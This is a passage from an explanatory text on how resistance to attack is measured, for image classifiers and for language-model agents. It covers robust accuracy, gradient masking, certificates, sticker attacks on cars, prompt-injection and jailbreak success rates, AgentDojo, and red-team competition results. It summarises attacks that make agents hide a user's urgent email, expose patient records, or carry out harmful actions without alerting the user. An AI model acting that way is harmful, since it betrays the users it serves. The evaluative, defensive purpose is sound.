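| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 distance of 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.22% | 42.66% | Not listed | Not listed |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

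Larger and newer models can also have a robust accuracy of zero. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tests CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. CLIP's ordinary accuracy averaged 61.4 per cent over eight collections of pictures, and its robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 was 0.0 per cent on every one. A deployer who buys an image classifier without asking about its resistance to attack should assume that someone with a copy of it can make it fail on almost any picture.

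The best models do much better than that, mostly because of adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data. The top CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 has risen from 44.04 per cent for a well-known 2018 model to 73.71 per cent for a 2024 model. Progress on the leaderboard may have slowed since then, as the newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. Higher scores have been claimed elsewhere. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0 per cent on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images, but RobustBench does not include it among its downloadable models.

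Perfect robust accuracy may be the wrong target. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90 per cent as models and datasets grew, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people. In those cases the attacker had changed what the picture showed, so the model was not clearly wrong. But the top model is still below that level, misclassifying about one picture in four under the attack.

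### What robustness costs

The top CIFAR-10 model in the table loses only about one percentage point of ordinary accuracy compared with the ordinary model beside it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, argues that the loss is generally much larger than papers on robust models suggest, because they rarely report how accurate an ordinary model is on the same task. He compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with several sets of ordinary models. On average, the robust models trailed the best ordinary model by 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the test. For about half of them, he found results for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, and there the average gap was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

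The choice of ordinary model for comparison can change a purchasing decision. On the table's figures, the robust CIFAR-10 model makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary one if attackers alter more than about 1.5 per cent of inputs. The best ordinary model that Bunzel lists is 99.5 per cent accurate. If it also gets nothing right under attack, the threshold rises to about 7 per cent. In the invented agency, 200 of 50,000 messages (0.4 per cent) are hostile. An agency whose classifier received the same share of hostile inputs would make fewer mistakes with either ordinary model than with the robust one.

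Counting mistakes treats them all as equally harmful, though. An ordinary mistake might send an enquiry to the wrong department, while an attacker picks the mistake that opens a door or releases a payment. A deployer should therefore estimate the harm from each kind of error before rejecting a defence because it lowers accuracy by a few points.

Resistance to attack also does not guarantee resistance to bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4 per cent correctly, but the three trained to resist attack classified only 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent correctly. They add that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Fog matters more than most of these for a driverless car, so its engineers would need to measure accuracy in fog separately.

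### Defences that hide the gradient

When a gradient attack fails, the model may be resistant, or the gradient may have stopped giving useful directions. For example, a defence might round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the picture reaches the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the loss doesn't change, the gradient is zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. The test then shows high robust accuracy. But pictures that fool the model still exist, because a change of eight brightness levels can push many values over a rounding boundary.

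Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined this problem in 2018 and called it "obfuscated gradients", though others call it gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows about the defence can recover useful gradients by querying the model or by using a different measure of error. The attacker can also replace the component that obscures the gradient with a smooth approximation while calculating the gradient, then try the resulting picture on the real model.

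Such tests have lowered the scores of several models on RobustBench. A model with a defence called MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place, but an attack that used a smooth approximation reduced its score to 73.10 per cent. Bunzel's 2026 comparison still gives the higher figure and describes the model as the most robust. Another model dropped from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers attacked it with images made to fool the model it was based on. A third, from 2020, fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent after more attempts with the same kinds of attack. Four other published defences from 2019 and 2020 have ordinary accuracies of about 89 to 94 per cent but robust accuracies below 1.5 per cent.

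Carlini and colleagues responded to failures like these with rules for testing. The designer of a defence should state a threat model and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The designer may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, but only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The test must also include adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, because the default settings of existing attacks were tuned to defeat older defences.

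They also ask attackers to keep to the stated limit. If a manufacturer claims resistance to changes of up to 8/255 and a tester succeeds with 30/255, the result doesn't disprove the claim. But it may show that the limit was too small to be useful in practice, which a buyer would want to know.

RobustBench restricts the defences it accepts. In general, a model must have non-zero gradients, give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when making a prediction. Croce and colleagues say that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness. The restrictions make the results of one standard attack more reliable, but the ranking gives little guidance about systems that do not meet them. A deployed product may well compress, crop or randomise a picture before the model receives it, so its deployer would need to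 test the whole sequence with attacks adapted to it.

### Guarantees within a radius

Testing a model with attacks can only lower the estimate of its robustness. Certified robustness establishes a minimum, with a proof that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. The proof covers every attack within that distance, including those not yet invented.

Randomised smoothing is a certification method that works with almost any classifier. The program makes many copies of a picture and adds different random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each one. The model classifies all the copies, and the system outputs the most common label. If the model labels almost all of the noisy copies "stop sign", a small change to the original picture won't change the system's output. The change shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly, but most of the new distribution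 overlaps with the old one, so "stop sign" must still be the most common label.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general formula, which uses the probabilities of the two most common answers under noise. In a simpler form, *p* is a lower bound on the probability of the top answer, and all the other answers together have at most 1 − *p*. The guaranteed radius is then

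*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and *R* is about 0.64. If *p* is one half or less, there is no guarantee. More noise increases the radius for a given *p*, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise, so *p* tends to fall.

The radius is an ℓ2 distance, and 0.64 is very little when spread across a large picture. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values equally, each can change by less than half of one brightness step. Changing every value by 8/255, the limit in the CIFAR tests, would give an ℓ2 distance of about 12. The certificate does cover a large change to a single value.

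The exact value of *p* is unknown, so the program estimates it from a sample and allows for sampling error. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, and the tester accepts a one in 1,000 chance that the bound is wrong, the tester can claim that *p* is at least 0.9931. This gives a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies in full agreement, the radius rises to about 1.91, so a hundred times as much computing extends the guarantee by about half. A computer can process the copies in parallel, but a car approaching a junction has little time to process 100,000 of them.

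Other methods trace through the network how far each possible change could affect the output. They can give an exact proof where smoothing gives only a very probable one, but they require special training, limit the model's design and need far more computing as the model grows. RobustBench lists one such model from 2020, with an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73 per cent on CIFAR-10. It scores 32.64 per cent under attack, and its developers can prove at least 32.24 per cent, so its true robust accuracy must lie between the two. For the top model, RobustBench gives only the upper limit of 73.71 per cent, which a better attack could lower.

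### Whether a certificate amounts to security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet make a deployed model secure and may give its users false confidence. A certificate shows how far a picture is from the nearest one that would get a different answer, but not whether the current answer is correct. If someone has already put stickers on a stop sign and the car's model sees a speed limit sign, the model may receive a valid certificate for "speed limit", and the guarantee then protects the wrong answer. Their extreme example is a useless classifier that gives the same answer to every picture, with a probability of 0.75, and would receive a certificate every time.

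Some researchers warn that certificates can help attackers, because the certified radius shows where there is no point in searching, and so they want only trusted people to see them. The usual distance limits also leave out many attacks. For example, rotating or shifting a picture can change almost every pixel value while leaving the object recognisable, and most certificates do not cover such changes. Certificates against evasion also do not cover theft of the model or hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training.

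These objections are strongest for a system in use, where nobody knows the correct answer in advance. They are much weaker for a test before deployment, because the testers have labelled, unattacked pictures and can count how many the model classifies correctly with a large enough radius. This certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius. An auditor could still rely on it, unlike an AutoAttack score, if a much better attack appeared the following year.

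Cullen and colleagues also see a modest use for certificates in operation. In their view, a deployer can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. A system could send inputs without one to human reviewers, who would also receive many difficult but harmless pictures. This review would still miss the stickers on the stop sign if the wrong answer had a certificate.

### Tests on commercial cars

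These scores all apply to an attacker who can set every pixel. Someone using a sticker has to cope with distance, angle and sunlight, and usually has no copy of the model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. Later tests of this kind used a single type of vehicle, so they showed an attack was possible but not how common the weakness was.

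Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the camera. They designed the stickers for each attack against two publicly available models, relying on the effect to carry over to the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both. They tried each of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, vehicle and sign three times, at 5 miles per hour in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

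Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, so the overall success rate was 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred from one model to another.

The average understates the risk for owners of the affected car. Both successful combinations involved the same vehicle model, from which two of the six stop sign attacks hid the sign every time. The laboratory results also did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest original transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 per cent, was one of the two that succeeded.

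An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight, so some of the 28 failures may hide a weakness. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the figure counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested only one vehicle model from each of four. They also did not test an attacker with a copy of a car's software, who would probably do better.

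### What the rest of the system changes

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be one reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the model at every moment when it might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack independently works 90 per cent of the time at each, it hides the sign on 35 per cent of approaches. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there needs only one success, so a false sign that works 10 per cent of the time at each moment would succeed on 65 per cent of approaches.

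Earlier researchers usually averaged the success rate over individual video frames or stretches of road. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks that had success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent by the old measures succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. This is an example of the gap between systems and models that Nolte and colleagues describe.

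However, memory cannot fully explain the road test results. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign detection, and the only car that the stickers fooled had it. Differences between the public models and the manufacturers' own models may matter more. If so, part of the cars' resistance depends on their software staying secret, and they would lose that part if the software leaked.

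Other systems need different measures of success. A face-recognition lock on an office door is like the false sign, because a single wrong match lets a burglar in. If the lock checks 30 video frames and an attack has an independent 1 per cent chance in each, the burglar gets in about 26 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore report successes per visit. They should also set limits on the attack that match what the attacker can do. A burglar doesn't need to keep every pixel within 8/255 and can wear anything that doesn't alarm the guard. In the tax fraud that Tuovinen and Halunen describe, the attackers took over the camera input, so no limit on pixel changes would have represented the attack.

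For many other classifiers, the size of the change hardly matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malicious software, where the attacker may rewrite as much of a program as they like provided it still does its damage. Someone trying to get misinformation past a content filter can change every word of a post if readers still understand it the same way. A tester of that filter would need people to judge whether each altered post keeps its meaning, and would count an attack as successful only if the post keeps its meaning and gets past the filter.

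Carlini and colleagues still defend tests with small pixel limits. They accept that these tests do not match real threats well and that passing them does not imply resistance to more realistic attacks. But they think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. The road tests do not refute this, since those attackers knew less than the laboratory tests assume. Low robust accuracy is therefore a good reason to investigate a system further, but even when it is high, the deployer still has to test the assembled product against the kinds of attacker it is likely to face.

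## Measuring resistance in language models and agents

Robust accuracy works for classifiers because each input has one correct class and the attacker may change the input only within a stated limit. Chatbots and email assistants have no single correct output and no stated limit on what an attacker may change, so their testers usually report an attack success rate instead. That rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as an attack, how many tries the attacker had and who decided whether an attack had worked.

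### Why the classifier's measure does not carry over

Text has no equivalent of the eight-step limit on brightness changes that testers set for photographs. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a writer can replace every word of a paragraph without changing its meaning. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email may also write the whole email, so there is no original to compare it with. Testers therefore have to define the permitted attacks by what the attacker controls, such as one incoming message of any length, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible messages.

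A successful attack is also harder to recognise than it is with a classifier, whose answer either matches the label or does not. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, the reply might be a refusal, a few lines of general history, a confident recipe that would never work, or real help. Having experts decide which of these count as failures is slow and expensive, so testers mostly leave the decision to a grader, which is often another language model and also makes mistakes.

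For an agent, the failure that matters is an action. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, checks for such failures. When the agent has finished, a short program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether an email went out or money moved. No grader has to interpret the agent's words, which can be misleading. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a test in which a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline.

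Testers should also report jailbreaks and prompt injections separately, because the two involve different attackers and different victims. A user who attempts a jailbreak sees every refusal and can try again at once, and the people in danger are usually outside the conversation. An attacker who plants a prompt injection in a document may never see the result.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports OpenAI's tests of that model, defines "direct" prompt injection as a user's attempt to override the instructions of the company that built the product. Indirect attacks are instead placed in material the model reads, such as a letter or web page. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks on the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol worked about 0.05 per cent of the time, and indirect ones 3.77 per cent. An average over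 equal numbers of each would be 1.9 per cent, which is far from both rates. An agency whose assistant reads letters from strangers needs the indirect figure, because those letters could contain indirect attacks.

### What an attack success rate has to state

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when a difference between two attack success rates justifies claiming that one system is safer or one attack stronger. They draw an analogy with medicine, where no doctor would conclude that a new drug is better just because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on an old one.

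They found much the same mistake in research on jailbreaks. One team reported that its method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests, against 31 per cent for an older method. But the team had drawn 392 responses to each request for its own method and judged success by the most promising one, while drawing only one response for the older method. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

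Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would produce a harmful response. They sent 160 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model, 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses vary more. For 83 per cent of the requests, their grader judged at least one response harmful. In an earlier study of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks on the same model, the best reached 88 per cent and most of the others less than 60. The studies' graders differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the success of some elaborate attacks comes from the number of tries.

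The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Dziemian and colleagues report a competition in which participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. They give the success rate as a share of attempts, which is 3.2 per cent. As a share of submissions, it would be 12.8 per cent, making the same models look four times as vulnerable.

A rate should also be reported with its threat model. In that competition, the attackers could read the conversation into which their text would go, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant knows much less. But the participants could not extend an attack over several exchanges, as a real attacker might. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as the frequency of attacks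 in real use.

Fixed attacks are easy to repeat and give every model the same test, but they are out of date by the time anyone uses them because people wrote them against earlier systems. Adaptive attacks are a harder test, and those in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) got past many published defences. The definition of success can vary even within a single study. In that paper's contest between human attackers, an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the automated attacks had to complete only the attacker's.

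The grader's errors enter the result in a simple way. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader is right about 80 per cent of the responses from both. Because the grader overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, the measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent. A reader would think one system clearly safer when only the grading differs. To show that this can happen in practice, they cite researchers who noticed that their graders often misclassified one model's particular style of refusal as compliance, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

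When a system resists most attacks, false alarms can outnumber real successes in the measured rate. Suppose 1 per cent of attacks succeed, and the grader recognises 90 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of failures. The measured rate will be about 2.9 per cent, and more than two-thirds of that will be false alarms. A tester who knows *t* and *f* can solve the formula for α to correct this, but if she puts *f* at 2.5 per cent instead of 2, her corrected figure drops to 0.4 per cent. When the true success rate is below about 1 per cent, the quality of the grading matters more than the number of attacks, so an auditor should ask how the testers checked it.

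Some tests are flawed before grading begins because they treat acceptable requests as prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests about political activities from a published collection of prohibited requests and found that only one clearly broke the provider's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. In another category, one supposedly harmful request asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work, and answering it is not a failure.

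A test report must also state which safeguards were on. Attackers who tried to hijack a browser agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without additional safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. A company that builds its own software around the model may not get the provider's safeguards with it, so it has to find out which figure is closer to its own case.

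Evaluations should report performance on ordinary tasks alongside the attack success rate, since an assistant that ignores every message would resist every attack. *StepGuard* (2026), a study of programs that check an agent's actions before it carries them out, measures both attack success and the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 63 per cent chance in 100. An outsider with a free email account can easily send 100 messages.

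A reported rate of 1 per cent is usually an average over many scenarios, and very different systems can have the same average. The table shows the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once.

| How the average of 1% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario fails 1% of the time | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Ten scenarios in 100 fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1.0% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
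| One scenario in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the bottom row, extra attempts don't help an attacker, but one who finds the weak scenario succeeds every time. The remedy also depends on the row. If the agency's assistant fails only when it opens one kind of attachment, the agency can stop accepting that kind. If it fails 1 per cent of the time in every scenario, the agency has no single route to close and has to limit the number of attempts or the damage each can do.

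The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems. A single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent for 10 attempts and 63 per cent for 100. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to work, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. The lower observed rates suggest that the model's weaknesses were concentrated in some scenarios.

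Dziemian and colleagues' results for the same model fit this explanation. About 60 of some 12,000 attempts succeeded, all in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. A deployer would learn more from knowing which 13 scenarios these were than from the average success rate of 0.5 per cent.

A result of zero needs similar care. The agency's 300 failed messages were still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 1 per cent (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). That limit held only for the kinds of attack tried, and only if the attempts were independent. If the testers had instead made 30 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and each scenario either always failed or never did, the 300 attempts would amount to only ten separate observations, and as many as 26 per cent of such scenarios could still be vulnerable.

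In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Nobody can draw a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, but if these scenarios were one, the result would imply with 95 per cent confidence that the agent is vulnerable in at most about 2.3 per cent of situations. The result also applies only to Anthropic's own software and the attacks it chose.

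### From AgentDojo to public competitions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test environment with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The agent handles email, bank transfers, travel bookings or office chat, and the testers plant an instruction where an outsider's text would appear, such as the body of an email. By 2026 the environment had more than 900 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack. Its designers also included a check that many later testers could copy, which is to ask the agent to carry out the attacker's task as if the user had requested it. If the agent can't do so, its failure to do the task under attack shows a lack of ability rather than resistance, and a more capable successor might well carry out the attack.

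The attacks in the original AgentDojo were relatively simple, as its designers acknowledged, so a good score on them is now weak evidence of resistance. *StepGuard* describes AgentDyn, a 2026 successor with longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Some of its outside text contains instructions that the agent ought to follow. An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would pass a simple injection test, but it would be useless to someone who asked it to return a parcel according to the shop's directions. In a third benchmark, AgentHarm, users openly ask an agent to commit fraud or harassment, so its results concern misuse rather than resistance to planted instructions.

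These collections change slowly, while people competing for money keep inventing new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments for prizes worth $171,800. In one successful attack, a user got a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Automated graders judged the entries first, and human experts handled appeals.

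The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and they defeated every model in every scenario. Direct attacks worked 5.7 per cent of the time and indirect ones 27.1 per cent. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, where the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 per cent. The reported combined rate is 12.7 per cent, although 62,000 out of 1.8 million is 3.4 per cent. The two figures probably differ because Zou and colleagues define the rate as successes per user session, and one session can contain many attempts.

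Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attack per scenario, the models failed in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. With ten, most failed in nearly all of them. These results apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven methods, which a criminal can obtain. They would overstate what a beginner could do.

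Dziemian and colleagues' competition was the sequel, with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios (37 of which counted towards the success rates). It was a more realistic test than its predecessor because, in 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and said nothing in its final response that would alert the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model scored the response. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools failed more often (4.8 per cent) than those that operate a computer screen (3.1 per cent) or write software (2.5 per cent).

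The drop from 27.1 per cent in the first competition to 3.2 per cent in the sequel does not measure progress, because the sequel used different models and scenarios, usually required concealment, and calculated its rate per attempt. Comparisons between models within the sequel are safer because participants saw the models under random names, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and their ranking changed little as the competition went on. However, participants chose which models to attack, a few skilled participants produced many of the successes, and the organisers switched off most models' ability to reason before answering. The paper's contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the test.

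The two competitions give buyers no reason to assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success rates and models' scores on a difficult science test, and with only 13 models, the link could have been due to chance. Zou and colleagues noted that GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on ability tests, but was not correspondingly more resistant to attack.

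### Jailbreaks measured by effort

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured resistance to jailbreaks by how long an expert needs to find one. It looks for "universal" jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the institute's Davies, explains that these let a user get help with a harmful process over many exchanges, unlike a trick that produces one offensive sentence. The institute's testers needed about 10 minutes to break one model and 7 hours to break another released six months later. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort for certain kinds of malicious request.

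Time is a useful measure because it approximates how much effort an attack takes. An attack that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts deters almost nobody if each attempt takes five seconds, whereas seven hours of skilled work would put off most casual users. But the measured time depends on one team's skill and prior knowledge. It also covers the requests that providers guard most closely, so a model that takes a long time to break on biological weapons may take only a short time on fraud. And the time needed to find a universal jailbreak applies only to the first person to find it, because later users can copy it.

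The institute's experts eventually bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, confirms this but also describes "huge strides" in safeguards and reports that protection varied between companies. Davies attributes the gains to the work companies put into safeguards. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Dziemian and colleagues found much the same for injections.

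In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do what used to take an expert a working day, measuring resistance in expert hours will overstate the effort an attacker with the program needs.

### The figures in system cards

Providers publish the most recent measurements themselves. Several use attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, so the results depend less on the provider's choice of attacks. The provider still decides which results to publish and how to present them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's comparison of its model with several others. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, adds that the benchmark used in this comparison has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that Anthropic developed it with Gray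 Swan and the British and American government institutes. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra uses a larger set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, and attacks generated by OpenAI's automated attacker.

| Model | Attacks | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 1,130 | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Anthropic |
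| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 | 15 | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |

The rates for Claude Opus 5 (2.0 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra (8.5 per cent) come from separate Gray Swan comparisons, which used different sets of attacks and may also have used different versions and safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both, with a rate of 20.0 per cent in one and 27.0 per cent in the other. Claude Opus 5 may well be more resistant than GPT-6 Astra, but the size of the gap can't be determined from these figures. Neither comparison includes the newer Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

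Even the ranking of models by resistance can change from one test to another. In OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 family, indirect attacks worked more often on Sol (3.77 per cent) than on Terra (3.32) or Luna (2.94). In the Gray Swan comparison that Schneier quotes, Sol was the most resistant of the family.

OpenAI usually reports how often the model withstood an attack, so the 0.21 per cent in the table appears in its card as 99.79 per cent. This makes the improvement from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent look modest, even though the share of successful attacks fell to about one eighteenth. OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the additional filters that protect the public product, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled. Results in different sections of the same card can therefore describe different systems.

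The same model can be nearly immune to attack in one setting and weak in another, so a result from one may not hold in the other. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment had failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt, as VentureBeat reports. With Anthropic's safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 per cent.

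### Whether resistance has improved

The best evidence of progress comes from running the same attacks on an older and a newer model. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. The attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. On Gray Swan's sets, the success rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent between two OpenAI models and from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent between two Anthropic models. Both companies have also stopped using older tests because their models had nearly perfect scores on them. These results, together with the longer times that the AI Security Institute's experts needed, are convincing evidence that attacks which used to work often now work much less often.

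An organisation that upgrades a model cannot assume that the new version resists attacks better in its own setting. According to cozypet, a personal site that quotes Anthropic's system card, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 6.0 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. But VentureBeat reports that in the browser test without safeguards, each generation up to Opus 4.8 did better than the last.

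Fixed sets of attacks also make strong models look more resistant than they are. Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, so most of their set came from models that were easy to defeat. None of the attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had defeated Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. A low attack success rate on the whole set therefore shows mainly that a model resists attacks designed for weaker models, but someone targeting that model will write new ones.

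Models may also score better on attacks that resemble ones they were trained on. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models so that it could fix the weaknesses. That is sensible, but it could partly explain later results on attacks from the same series of competitions. OpenAI guards against this problem in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an automated attacker that it did not use in training. This makes the high refusal rates it reports there more persuasive, though OpenAI also built the attacker.

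There is stronger evidence that determined attackers still succeed. They succeeded against every model in both competitions and every system that the AI Security Institute tested. In the second competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. One family of nearly identical attacks from a single participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic reported a success rate of 1 per cent against an adaptive attacker and said that this was still a meaningful risk and that the problem was not solved.

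These findings are compatible because better training and filters stop most known attacks and make new ones harder to find, but a skilled person with enough time usually still finds one. How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. A bored teenager may give up after ten refusals, but the violent former husband in the agency's threat model needs only one attempt to succeed and has a strong motive to keep trying. A low success rate per attempt helps against him mainly if someone notices the failed attempts and stops him before he makes many more.

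## Testing whether the system leaks personal data

A system's ordinary answers can reveal a good deal about the people in its data, so an attacker does not always have to make it misbehave. In the example of the clinic's HIV patients, the attacker learns a man's diagnosis from the model without entering the clinic's database, so nothing unusual appears in the database's access logs. The attack on the model is itself a privacy breach, but a security team that looks only for intruders would miss it, as would a privacy officer who checks only who can open the records.

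### Four kinds of leak

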